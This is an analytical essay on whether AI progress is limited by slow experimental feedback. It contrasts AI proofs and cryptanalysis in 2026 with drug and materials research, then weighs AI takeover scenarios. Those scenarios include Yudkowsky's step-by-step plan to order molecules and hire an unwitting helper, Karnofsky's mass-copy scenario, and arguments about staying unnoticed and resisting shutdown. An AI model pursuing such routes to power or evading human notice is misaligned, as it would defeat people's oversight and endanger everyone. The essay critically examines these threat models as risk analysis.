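In 2026 AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures and found weaknesses in encryption without physical experiments. In medicine and materials science they proposed promising candidates, but people or robots still had to make and test them. Physics lies in between, because AI can now do most of the calculations, but only measurements can show which theory describes nature.

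The cost of feedback, meaning the time and money it takes to find out whether an answer is right, explains most of this pattern.

| Field | What shows whether an answer is right | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Running the program on the suspect input | Seconds or minutes |
| Formal mathematics | Running a proof-checking program | Minutes or hours |
| Breaking a cipher | Recovering a secret key or forging a signature | Minutes to days, if the attack is practical |
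| New materials | Making a sample and measuring it | Days to months |
| Drugs | Trials in people | Years |
| New laws of physics | Observations, sometimes with a purpose-built machine | Years or decades |

Kelly took his examples (ageing, fusion and particle physics) from the slow end of this range.

### The proofs of 2026

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

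On 6 October the company released 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, called it one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics and singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximate answer than a standard method gives, so computer scientists expect that no fast method can do it. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Three computer scientists had hurried out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In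 on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Later in October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a simple formula's estimate. The formula gives 50,849,235 primes below a billion, and the true number is 50,847,534.

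The Riemann hypothesis reverses Kelly's argument, because only reasoning could prove it. Mathematicians had already checked more than 12 trillion cases by computer and found no exception, but the hypothesis covers infinitely many cases, so no amount of checking would be enough. The same is true of a result about multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, that OpenAI released on 24 November. It establishes how fast the work must grow with the size of the grid and, as Aaronson explains, proves that no method can do better. Testing methods one at a time could not show that.

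These proofs needed no new measurements, but they did need many chips, an expert and a large stock of human mathematics. OpenAI's October results used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Riemann proof took far more work. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but had raised a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Alpöge then guided Claude for months, and the argument uses most of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which draws on press reports and Alpöge's own statement.

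### Why a proof checker gives instant feedback

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and wrote no paper. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result by a fixed rule. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and rewrites 2*m* + 2*n* as 2(*m* + *n*). If the author types 2(*m* + 2*n*) by mistake, the kernel rejects that step.

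When a proof checker rejects a step, an AI can correct it within seconds. It can also split a long proof into thousands of smaller claims and work on many at once, because the software checks each one separately. The results have no random error, so no check needs repeating. A drug trial, by contrast, gives one uncertain answer after months or years and often does not show why the drug failed.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows how much faster a computer can check a proof than a person can read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted all of the proof's roughly 1.5 million parts in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and that a second, independent checker took about 28 minutes. The version written out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

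Some AI proofs of 2026 had no Lean version. A model can still search its own written proof for gaps, because the proof contains everything needed to judge it, but this is much less reliable than a Lean check. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians had so far retracted several AI results without a Lean check and none with one. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

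Even a perfect checker confirms only that the code proves the formal statement it contains, not that this statement correctly expresses the intended theorem. This was a minor difficulty for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

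The Yang–Mills proof took longer to settle because there was no agreed statement of the problem. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, was still comparing OpenAI's formal definitions with the standard ones on 3 November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The human part of the check took weeks, although the computer's part was routine.

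Checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in them in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by writing a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. This is the checker that finished in 3 minutes 15 seconds. He had not seen any AI exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

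### What the checker does not measure

In September, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could solve major open problems. But they objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which is the real aim of mathematics. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists feared that a flood of true-or-false verdicts would crowd out this work. A solved problem is like a surrogate measure in drug research, and AI companies have learned to improve the measure directly.

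The Unique Games proof supports their view. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards such a proof for years and is married to Aaronson, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argued that standards of understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs already exceed what any one person can absorb. Human experts have worked through one of the AI proofs, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Aaronson expects that doing the same for the full hypothesis will take years.

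If progress means human understanding, mathematics still moves at a human pace. Power does not depend on understanding in the same way, because a computer can run an algorithm that nobody understands. But most of the new theorems have little use outside mathematics. OpenAI's October method for multiplying whole numbers broke a barrier from the 1960s, yet by Aaronson's rough figures it would save less than one part in a trillion on numbers with a billion digits. One reader of Aaronson's blog, who wrote that the Riemann hypothesis "ain't going to pay the bills", asked instead for better treatments for disease and a workable fusion reactor, which are nearly the same examples Kelly used.

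### Encryption and software

Cryptography is the branch of mathematics where a new idea can have immediate practical effects. Banks, websites and messaging services protect data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve fast enough to break the protection. If somebody finds a shortcut, the protection fails without any change to the hardware.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had helped researchers weaken a proposed signature scheme and a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found more serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the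 public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They told the US government before the announcement, and they are withholding their methods.

The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and, according to the statement, have always existed. Generations of specialists had looked for such flaws without finding these. The discovery is strong evidence that existing knowledge can contain valuable conclusions people have missed, and that a better reasoner can reach them without a laboratory.

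It also had practical consequences. On 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement, the US government urged organisations to move to the post-quantum standards as soon as possible, and eight large companies endorsed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

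An attacker who knows a weakness can in principle use it as soon as they have the necessary computers and access to the data. Defenders have to find every system that uses the old method, replace it and check that the replacement works with everything else, which takes months even for two of the best-equipped software companies. Most of the slow practical work therefore falls on the defenders, whereas Kelly expected it to hold back whoever had the new idea.

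AI models have also become very good at finding flaws in software, including the bugs in proof checkers that Breitner describes. This work does involve experiments, which anyone with a copy of the program can do by running it. But these experiments cost almost nothing, and because they use an exact copy of the real program, there is almost no gap between simulation and reality like the one that makes virtual cells unreliable.

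These cases refute the general claim that thought alone can give no power. Someone who could secretly read messages or enter websites would have real power, and it would come from an insight rather than a new machine. The cases do not show that thought would be enough without networks, because other people had already built the computers, connected them and put valuable things on them. In the Second World War, British codebreakers needed about two hundred special machines, a staff of nearly 10,000 and radio stations to intercept German messages, and the navy still had to act on what they learned. An attacker today finds far more of the necessary equipment already in place.

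Even in the digital world, a security flaw gives access only to the systems that have it, and its value falls as defenders repair them. Governments and companies will hurry to fix the most valuable flaws once they learn of them. How much power the access gives depends on what the connected machines control, which in a modern economy includes payments, communications and much industrial equipment.

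### Physics

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for results they had worked out but never published, so that AI models could not have read the answers. Each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60 per cent in September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90 per cent. According to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Astra eventually got 49 of the 50 right and found mistakes in several of the human answers. The computing cost less than three dollars a problem.

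Raju concluded that AI had almost exhausted well-defined calculations and that only open research questions remained. Physicists can check a calculation by doing it a second way, but they need observations to check a new law of nature. The Huxiu article reports that AI has made no major physics discovery that physicists generally recognise. It also describes a researcher who used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal for quantum gravity, a theory that would unite Einstein's gravity with quantum mechanics. No experiment can test the proposal at present, and no program can verify it.

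Part of the reason is the energy required. Physicists expect quantum gravity's effects to become strong at around 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts, and the Large Hadron Collider reaches about 14,000, almost a million billion times less. Astronomers might find indirect signs, and a clever enough theorist might think of a test that needs much less energy. Until one of these happens, a proof checker could at most confirm that a proposal's conclusions follow from its assumptions.

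The Yang–Mills proof fits this division. Collider experiments had supported the theory's predictions for about fifty years, and the proof shows that the mathematics behind those predictions is sound, as physicists had mostly assumed.

### New materials

In 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 new crystals that its AI system GNoME predicted would be stable. By then, outside laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 500. Two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the list in 2024 and found little evidence that the compounds were new, credible and useful. Many looked like small variations on known materials. Ranking candidates by predicted stability narrows the search, but a stable crystal may be impossible to make by any known method, or may have no use.

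Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, proposes crystals that should have a property the researcher specifies. In the team's one laboratory test, they asked for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of the suggested crystals and measured 169, which is close for a first attempt. A chemist later objected that the compound had been known since the 1970s in a form with less regularly arranged atoms. Robots can now run the same cycle of making and measuring, as they do at the A-Lab in Berkeley, which reduces the resources needed for feedback but doesn't eliminate them.

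### Drugs

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most fully tested drug so far that AI helped invent from the start. The company's software identified a protein that might drive idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then helped design a molecule to block that protein. The company had a drug candidate in about 18 months, when about four years is common. In June 2025 researchers published results from a trial with 71 patients in China. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had fewer than twenty patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The work had begun around 2019, so most of the time went on tests after the design was finished.

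Another candidate, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, got further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had met its goals in two Phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come before approval. Its inventors had relied heavily on computer simulation and machine learning to choose the molecule, but they already knew which protein to block because an earlier drug had shown that blocking it helps.

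A 2024 review led by the Boston Consulting Group counted clinical trial results for molecules from companies built around AI. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the industry's usual rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the industry average.

We would expect this difference if Kelly is right. Chemists have decades of data on which kinds of molecule are poisonous or fail to reach the bloodstream, so a better reasoner can rule out many bad ones before testing them. But often nobody has observed whether blocking a certain protein helps sick people. The figures don't prove much, however. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, and companies decide for themselves which projects count as AI-designed.

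Early results can also mislead. The company Recursion used AI to pick an existing compound for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Scans after a year of treatment looked promising, but the improvement did not last in longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the project in May 2025.

### Did AI arrive late, or is the feedback slow?

Believers in fast progress can object that medicine and materials lag only because good AI reached them later. Mathematics gives this objection some support. Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, but Alpöge released the proof in November, so the August failure was not a sign of a permanent barrier. The Huxiu article puts physics only six to twelve months behind mathematics.

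The dates do not support the objection for drugs. The first molecule that its makers described as AI-designed entered a human trial in January 2020, more than five years before AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers dropped it after Phase 1. But AI in 2020 was very weak by present standards. A drug designed with the models of late 2026 could not have finished its trials yet, so nearly all the clinical evidence on AI-designed drugs concerns older systems.

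Drug development times could distinguish the two explanations. If AI arrived late, the whole process from idea to proven drug should get shorter as models improve. If feedback is the obstacle, the design stage should shrink while trials take about as long as before, so testing should take up a growing share of the total.

The Phase 2 success rate is an even better measure, because it shows how often the thinking done before treating patients was right. At 40 per cent, a company needs on average two and a half candidates for each success, compared with one and a quarter at 80 per cent. Results from about fifty molecules designed with recent models would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 60 per cent from one of 40. A clear rise would mean that better reasoning can replace failed experiments, even in biology.

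Researchers could get an answer sooner by running the Einstein Test twice with the same AI, once with the experiments it requests and once without. If it did equally well without them, that would mean earlier systems lacked ability rather than data.

The two explanations overlap, however. AI companies improve their models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the right answers, which is easy where a computer can grade the attempts. AI may therefore have become good at mathematics and programming first because feedback is easier to get there, and it may reach other fields later because feedback is harder to get. Easy checking is not enough on its own. A computer could check a proof about whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, as easily as it checked the Riemann proof, but that question was still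 open in late November 2026.

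## Do stories of AI takeover assume the resources they need?

The best-known stories of AI takeover do assume resources, though several of these are now easy to get. An AI with an internet connection can order materials and hire people, as anyone else can. The stories are much less plausible where the AI invents a powerful machine that works without testing, and where nobody notices in time to stop the AI.

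People who take the danger of AI takeover seriously saw early that it is hard to explain how an AI would get the resources it needs. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a forum post from 2014 or earlier, asked readers how an AI on an internet-connected computer could come to control "substantial physical resources". It invited ideas that ordinary scientists would find plausible within fifteen years, and discouraged relying heavily on advanced nanotechnology.

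### Molecules by post

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, would kill everyone. He claims there that a powerful enough mind with a moderately good channel to the outside world could easily become independent of human industry and overpower everyone. His example is a "lower-bound" plan, one that a superintelligence could carry out even if it thought of nothing better. In outline:

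1. The AI gets access to the internet.
2. It orders custom-made molecules from companies that deliver them by post.
3. It bribes or persuades someone, who does not know that an AI is involved, to combine them.
4. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds better machines.
5. Those machines copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

This story retells the Singularity Institute's old one about the peptide laboratories, but adds a hired helper and a darker ending. It assumes at least six things.

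| What the story needs | How hard it is to get in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network access | Easy. Companies sell AI agents that browse the web and send emails |
| Money | Fairly easy for a few small orders, though someone has to provide an account |
| Willing suppliers | Many firms make molecules to order, but some check their customers and orders |
| A helper | Easy to find for one errand, harder to keep for a long project without questions |
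| A design that works first time | Nobody has a working design for such a factory |
| Secrecy | Plausible for one parcel, much harder for years of laboratory work |

Sceptics used to treat network access as a serious obstacle to AI takeover. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay from the former Singularity Institute, describes how safety researchers once argued about how strictly developers would isolate a dangerous system, assuming that nobody would connect it to the open internet. Developers then trained their models on internet text and let them write and run programs, and customers connected the models to their own tools. A developer can still isolate a particular model, so assuming network access might be wrong for one system, but it is reasonable for AI in general.

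Yudkowsky also points out that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2. Those critics did underestimate AI on that problem, but AlphaFold learned from proteins whose structures had already been measured, and nobody has measured a microscopic factory of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

Elsewhere in the same post, Yudkowsky gives a good reason to doubt that the design would work the first time. He argues that controlling a superintelligence is so hard because people must succeed on the "first critical try", whereas science normally allows unlimited retries. He adds that nobody could train an AI through a thousand failed attempts at a drastic act, such as destroying the world's AI chips, "because people will notice". An AI that needed many attempts to build its factory would have a similar problem.

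Its failures would admittedly do less harm, since a vial of molecules that does nothing is harmless, and a better engineer needs fewer attempts. But every attempt means another order and another errand for the helper, so secrecy becomes less plausible the more testing the design needs. If each round has a 2 per cent chance of making somebody suspicious, the chance of getting through fifty rounds unnoticed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

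### Is intelligence the same as power?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to a more general assumption behind such stories, that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that Bostrom makes this assumption and treats very great intelligence as "virtual omnipotence". Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. For example, an elephant's brain weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, but elephants do not rule mice.

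MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom never claimed an AI would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees although human power has limits, and an AI would need only a similar advantage over humans. The reply also argues that the gap between AI and humans could be far larger than the one between elephants and mice. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The reply concludes that advances that would have taken people tens of thousands of years could arrive within days.

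That conclusion is almost pure thinkism, because it counts a year of thinking as a year of technological progress. A footnote withdraws much of it, granting that if a breakthrough needed a machine like Kelly's collider, the AI might be limited more by resources than by thinking speed, and would be easier for people to monitor. The reply also imagines someone who travels back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and could perhaps come to dominate that age. But this example skips the step that Davis doubts, because the traveller brings the technology along.

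Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website, Idle Words. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking's intellect would not help him, and an AI on a server would also have to persuade others to act for it. Cegłowski also cited the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s, in which soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the birds.

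These comparisons are funny but not very convincing. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that Hawking could hire someone to catch the cat, and that people, unlike cats, can be persuaded or paid. It adds that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side, and the rest of the emu story supports this. After the soldiers left, the government paid farmers a bounty for each bird they killed, and in 1934 farmers claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months.

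Cegłowski makes a much better comparison with the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways include a brilliant professor but cannot build a boat. He said that if someone stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making chips again, because the ability to make chips belongs to a civilisation and not to individual minds.

MIRI responds that one rack of computers could hold several villages of Einsteins who share every insight immediately. That would give the castaways plenty of colleagues, but they would still lack mines, furnaces and machine tools. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more relevant answer in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI would not be on an island, because it could run on human computers and use human robots and laboratories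 to build better ones until it no longer needed the human ones. This accepts Cegłowski's point that power depends on a civilisation's tools, but adds that the tools already exist. People own and guard those tools, so the AI would still have to gain access to them.

### Factories, materials and tests

In a 2022 critique of Yudkowsky's story and two similar ones, James Fodor argued that more brainpower might not speed up research very much. He wrote that the number of academic articles published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. That figure is probably too high, since scientific output is commonly estimated to double every fifteen to seventeen years, which implies growth of about 17 to 25 times. His point still holds with the lower figure, although the number of articles is a poor measure of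 thinking.

Fodor thought that progress often has to wait for better data or for earlier ideas. He noted that several people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that many people can make a discovery once the groundwork exists. One reader replied that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than people, so the groundwork would accumulate faster too. The reader added that prices in many industries fall predictably as investment grows, which suggests that effort does produce progress. But in those industries the effort includes factories and production as well as thought.

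Fodor also rejected one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He answered that a scientist cannot research against itself, because research involves many unknowns and has no clear measure of success.

Fodor listed what new weapons technology needs besides intelligence, including precise manufacturing equipment, particular raw materials, repeated testing and know-how that people gain only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Fodor expected even an advanced AI to need years to design and build a microscopic factory. He also argued that it would have to test any new weapon to know that it worked, and that hiring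 people online would not be enough to do all this in a few months.

The two examples exaggerate the delay, since modern governments buy ships and aircraft slowly. In 1940 an American company finished the first airframe of the P-51 Mustang fighter about a hundred days after the order. But the company already had a factory, a trained workforce and an engine from another firm. This suggests that urgency can greatly shorten the work for someone who already has the facilities.

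Yudkowsky chose his example partly because it seems to escape this problem. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that the hoped-for ability to build objects atom by atom would make it easier to produce new weapons cheaply and in large numbers with "an extremely small manufacturing base". However, GiveWell was highly uncertain whether anyone could make tiny machines that copy themselves.

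Such machines would remove several obstacles at once. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND wrote in Scientific American in May 2025 that an AI would need four things to wipe out humankind:

- the aim of doing so;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without human support.

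His team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. Self-copying machines would supply the second and fourth, and the AI would then need people for only one errand. Much of the story therefore depends on whether an AI could build such machines.

### The attempt to build with diamond

The machines in Yudkowsky's story are "diamondoid", meaning made of a very stiff material like diamond. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) investigated how far scientists had got with such machines. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed shrinking the factory until it could assemble products molecule by molecule. In the early 2000s a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build one. It planned to place individual atoms on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then do this in many places at once. It expected to finish these steps by 2023 and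 to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

The first step is to make a tool that holds two carbon atoms, presses them onto a diamond surface and leaves them there. The tool cannot grip a single atom by friction, so it has to bond with its load and then break the bond at the right moment. The group's calculations showed that the load might well stay attached to the tool. In one set of simulations, a tool tipped with germanium deposited the atoms once in five attempts, and one tipped with silicon never did. A later, more detailed simulation found that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also predicted that two tools could fuse if they touched.

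Nearly everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team and began work on the project in 2008. Researchers need a clear image of the surface to check whether a tool has placed an atom correctly, and such images are very hard to get on diamond. Its surface is hard to prepare, and a microscope tip that loses its fine point has to be moved to a metal sample for repair and then back again. After ten months Moriarty's team had a few blurred images. It switched to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any atoms on diamond.

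Moriarty told titotal that the scenario was "a long, long, loooong way" off. IBM researchers had used a microscope tip to write their company's initials in xenon atoms, but thirty-three years later nobody had used such tips to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that factories like Drexler's would arrive by 2010. titotal guessed that at the 2023 pace of research they were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all.

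Ten months of work in one laboratory is weak evidence about what a superintelligence with a large budget could do. One reader of the post said that at least two private companies were still pursuing the goal. The episode is more useful as an example of how thought can go wrong, because theorists spent years calculating the best tool for a surface that almost nobody could see clearly. But Moriarty warned in a 2004 debate, before his experiments, that even the simplest step was close to impossible in practice, so an AI that understood laboratory work as well as he did might have started with silicon.

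### If the example fails

Yudkowsky offers the story as one example of what a superintelligence could do, so readers of titotal's post argued about how much it matters if the example fails. One imagined a passenger who warns that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader's point was that the passenger could still be right but should be somewhat less confident. Another replied that the real worry was a saboteur on board, who could sink the ship in ways other than exploding its boilers.

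The two readers' disagreement depends on whether the other routes could fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes to power, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, and ruling out one route lowers it only to 61 per cent. But if all ten need some untested invention to work quickly, and the chance of that is 5 per cent, the chance that any route succeeds cannot exceed 5 per cent, however many there are. A route that replaces diamond with another material still needs experiments, while one that uses existing weapons or money does not.

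Yudkowsky and Soares now argue mainly from biology, where working molecular machines already exist. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes kinesin, a protein that carries cargo through nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. titotal also considers biological approaches the most promising, and cites researchers who fold DNA into tiny devices. These examples make the general idea more credible by showing that molecular machines are possible, but they do not show that an AI could design new ones without failed batches.

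In the comments on titotal's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could build a self-copying factory within a few years. He put the chance of something like it at about 50 per cent, and the chance that it would use diamond at about 5 per cent. titotal agreed that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria were very probably possible, but thought that experiments would delay a secret project. Laboratory staff work at a human pace, and people would also have to build any automated laboratory that replaced them.

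Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed secrecy and was imagining superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants", which might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal asked whether some of the servants wouldn't warn the rest of the world. The engineering in Kokotajlo's version is more believable than in the story of the parcel and the beaker, but his version starts with the AIs in charge of a country. They already have much of the power that the invention was supposed to give them, so the main question becomes how they got control of the country.

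### Takeover without an invention

Other stories don't need the invention. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity through numbers. Because developing a model takes far more computing than running it, he estimated that whoever built the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, and an earlier date would lower the estimate. For comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025.

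Karnofsky acknowledges that his AIs have to find property and servers that people cannot shut down, where they can make plans and build military equipment. He suggests they might earn these, get them by trickery, or already be running much of the economy. He also states his largest assumption, that AIs around the world would work together against humans. titotal doubted this in the discussion with Kokotajlo, expecting at least some AIs to betray the others' plan in return for human help.

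According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists what AI would have to do much better first, including planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Most of the list consists of abilities. The only resource on it is access to real-world systems, which depends mostly on what people choose to connect to AI.

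The essay *Takeover Not Required* tells a story in which the AI does not need to seize anything. It describes two investment firms with equally good AIs. One pays a team to understand every trade before making it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money, and cautious firms lose out. The essay predicts that the same competition will put AI in control of power grids and other essential systems, and that the most capable AI will get the most control.

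The first half of this story is well supported, since companies have eagerly connected AI to their systems. The argument about competition is weaker, because it holds only if mistakes cost less than checking. That may be true of small trades but is doubtful for a power station, where one error can cost more than years of skipped checks would save. Regulators and insurers can also require checks from every firm, so that careful firms are not at a disadvantage.

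The essay then argues that people could not take back control. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electric power for two minutes as a tribute, but dropped the idea after protests about the cost and danger. Instead, President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down an AI that hospitals and businesses rely on would cost far more, and governments would have to agree on the danger while experts still disputed it.

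Edison's case is a weak guide to what people would do in an emergency, because the shutdown they refused was ceremonial. In the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow Covid-19, despite fierce disagreement. But they kept electricity and the internet running, and relied on them more than ever. Shutting down AI would be easiest while few essential services depend on it, though the danger would also be hardest to prove then.

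## Does intelligence itself obtain money, tools and allies?

Intelligence helps people obtain money, tools and allies, but how much it helps depends on what they start with and whether other people trust them. Critics of takeover stories say an AI would need these resources in addition to intelligence. Yudkowsky's main reply is that humans got all of them by being intelligent, so a more intelligent AI could get them too.

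### Humans began with nothing

He made this argument in 2007 in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. Five million years ago, he writes, other animals fought with claws, shells and venom, which our ancestors lacked. Our ancestors' fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal. An observer comparing the animals' weapons would have dismissed our ancestors and laughed at the idea that they might one day alter DNA, since a finger is far too big to get hold of a molecule. Yet their descendants built nuclear weapons and learned to edit genes.

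Some people ask where an AI would get its money, or say that intelligence is no match for a gun. Yudkowsky replies that the first humans had neither money nor guns, and that people invented both. He counts charm as part of intelligence because it also comes from the brain. By intelligence he means whatever separates humans from all other animals, and he thinks the doubters are picturing a socially inept chess grandmaster instead.

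The argument shows that what someone owns today is a poor guide to what they may own later, but it is much weaker evidence that they could get it quickly. Our ancestors were making stone tools at least 2.6 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so our species spent about 96 per cent of its history without farms. Guns are less than a thousand years old.

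Individual brains also can't explain most of the gain. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but no metal, writing or money. Afterwards the population grew, and people accumulated knowledge, often by trial and error, and taught it to their children.

An Australian expedition shows how much that stock matters. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion beside Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate flour made from a local fern, but they probably did not know how to prepare it to remove a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They were intelligent but lacked knowledge that other people had built up over many generations. Their companion John King survived because he found allies in the Yandruwandha, who fed him.

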